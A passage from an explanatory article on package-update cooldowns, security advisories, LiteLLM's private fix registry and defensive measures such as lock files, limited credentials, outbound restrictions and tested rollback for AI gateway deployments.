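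An attacker could also wait for a genuine advisory. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, automatically lifts the cooldown on a package when the version in use has a known flaw. The attacker can't easily fake the record of that flaw, but if the exception covers every newer version of the package, it also covers a malicious one published an hour ago.

It is safer to exempt from the cooldown only the exact version that the advisory names as the fix. PyPI shows how to do this in pip by requesting that version and setting the cooldown to zero for one command. That setting applies to everything the command installs, including new indirect dependencies. uv can change the cooldown for one package and leave it in place for the rest.

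When a security fix is exempt from the cooldown only once it has an advisory, the exemption often starts too late. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) compared the dates of fixes and advisories for several package indexes. For Python packages, 64.5% of advisories came after the fix, with a median delay of 19 days. An update tool would hold such a fix for the full cooldown, while attackers could already be studying the code. Maintainers can avoid this by publishing the advisory with the fix.

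Checking how a release was published doesn't solve the problem either, because an urgent fix made by hand and an attack with a stolen account can leave the same evidence. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional rule in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier releases. With the rule on, pnpm couldn't install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of these failures came from one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older release series. Comparing releases only within the same series allowed that fix, but it also allowed one of the malicious Axios releases.

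### LiteLLM's private registry

LiteLLM has tried giving some users a fix before attackers can see it. On 6 October 2026, the company finished fixing a critical flaw that could let anyone able to reach a gateway become its administrator. It put the fixed versions on a private package server that only its enterprise customers could use, and tried to notify all of them. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October.

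Customers who updated during those three weeks mostly didn't have to choose between speed and caution, because they could test the new version for several days while the flaw was still secret. LiteLLM called the trial a success and plans a permanent private registry for fixes to the most severe flaws.

The trial also showed that this approach takes a lot of work. LiteLLM had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of the three weeks on fixes for older versions. The company had increased the number of these releases in the same period, and had relaxed the approval rule that the October attacker exploited for the same reason. Making sure customers had installed the fix was harder than building the registry and delayed disclosure of the flaw by a week.

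A permanent registry would leave users without access running the same vulnerable code, with neither the fix nor a warning that would let them take the gateway offline. If an attacker finds the flaw independently, or gets the private version from a customer, those users are worse off than if LiteLLM had published everything at once. The trial avoided this problem because the flaw affected only gateways with an enterprise licence, but the problem will arise as soon as LiteLLM uses the registry for a flaw in the free edition. LiteLLM is considering how to include open-source users, though the more people it admits, the harder it will be to keep a fix secret.

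Secrecy also depends on LiteLLM's own security. From 10 October, the attacker behind version 1.107.0 controlled all the company's repositories. LiteLLM hasn't said whether the unpublished fix was in one of them, but if it was, the attacker could have studied it for more than two weeks before most people knew the flaw existed.

### Measures that reduce both harms

Some precautions help whether the danger comes from a malicious release or an old flaw, so they make the choice of delay less critical.

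#### Lock files

A lock file keeps new releases out until the operator chooses to accept them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration of the risk of not using one. Researchers at the security company SafeDep published a harmless script that named a dependency without fixing its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because no malicious version of the dependency existed yet. Once an attacker published one, the unchanged script would install it on the next run.

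A lock file can also speed up security fixes, because an operator can change the version of one package, leave hundreds of others as they are, and test only what that change affects. The operator still has to audit the locked versions regularly.

#### Limited credentials

A gateway needs keys for its model providers, but not an engineer's SSH key or a token for publishing packages. If those aren't on the machine, neither malware nor an attacker who breaks in through a known flaw can steal them.

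Real Python recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions for the credentials that remain. Where a provider allows it, giving each application its own key with a low spending limit makes a theft less costly and easier to trace.

#### Restricted outgoing connections

Malware that steals passwords has to send them somewhere. A gateway allowed to contact only its database and its model providers couldn't have reached the address that the March malware used.

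The same restriction would have limited the flaw in LMDeploy, which fetched images from any address a user supplied. An attacker could therefore make the server request data from internal systems, including cloud services that issue credentials. A firewall that blocked the server from those systems would have stopped such requests even before the operator installed a fix.

The restriction is less effective if the list of permitted addresses includes a site where anyone can store data. The ShadowRay attackers, for example, distributed their program through GitLab and GitHub. Developers' laptops are also harder to restrict than servers, because developers need to reach many more sites.

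#### Tested rollback

An operator who can quickly return to the previous version can risk installing a security fix sooner, because a faulty update will cause a shorter outage. Going back usually takes more than keeping the previous container image. A new version may change the format of a database so that the old version can't read it, so operators should test going back before an outage requires it.

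Rolling back a security fix brings back the flaw, so the operator may need to take the service off the public internet until a working fix is ready. After installing a malicious release, the operator has to roll it back, replace every credential the package could reach, and rebuild the machine from a clean image.
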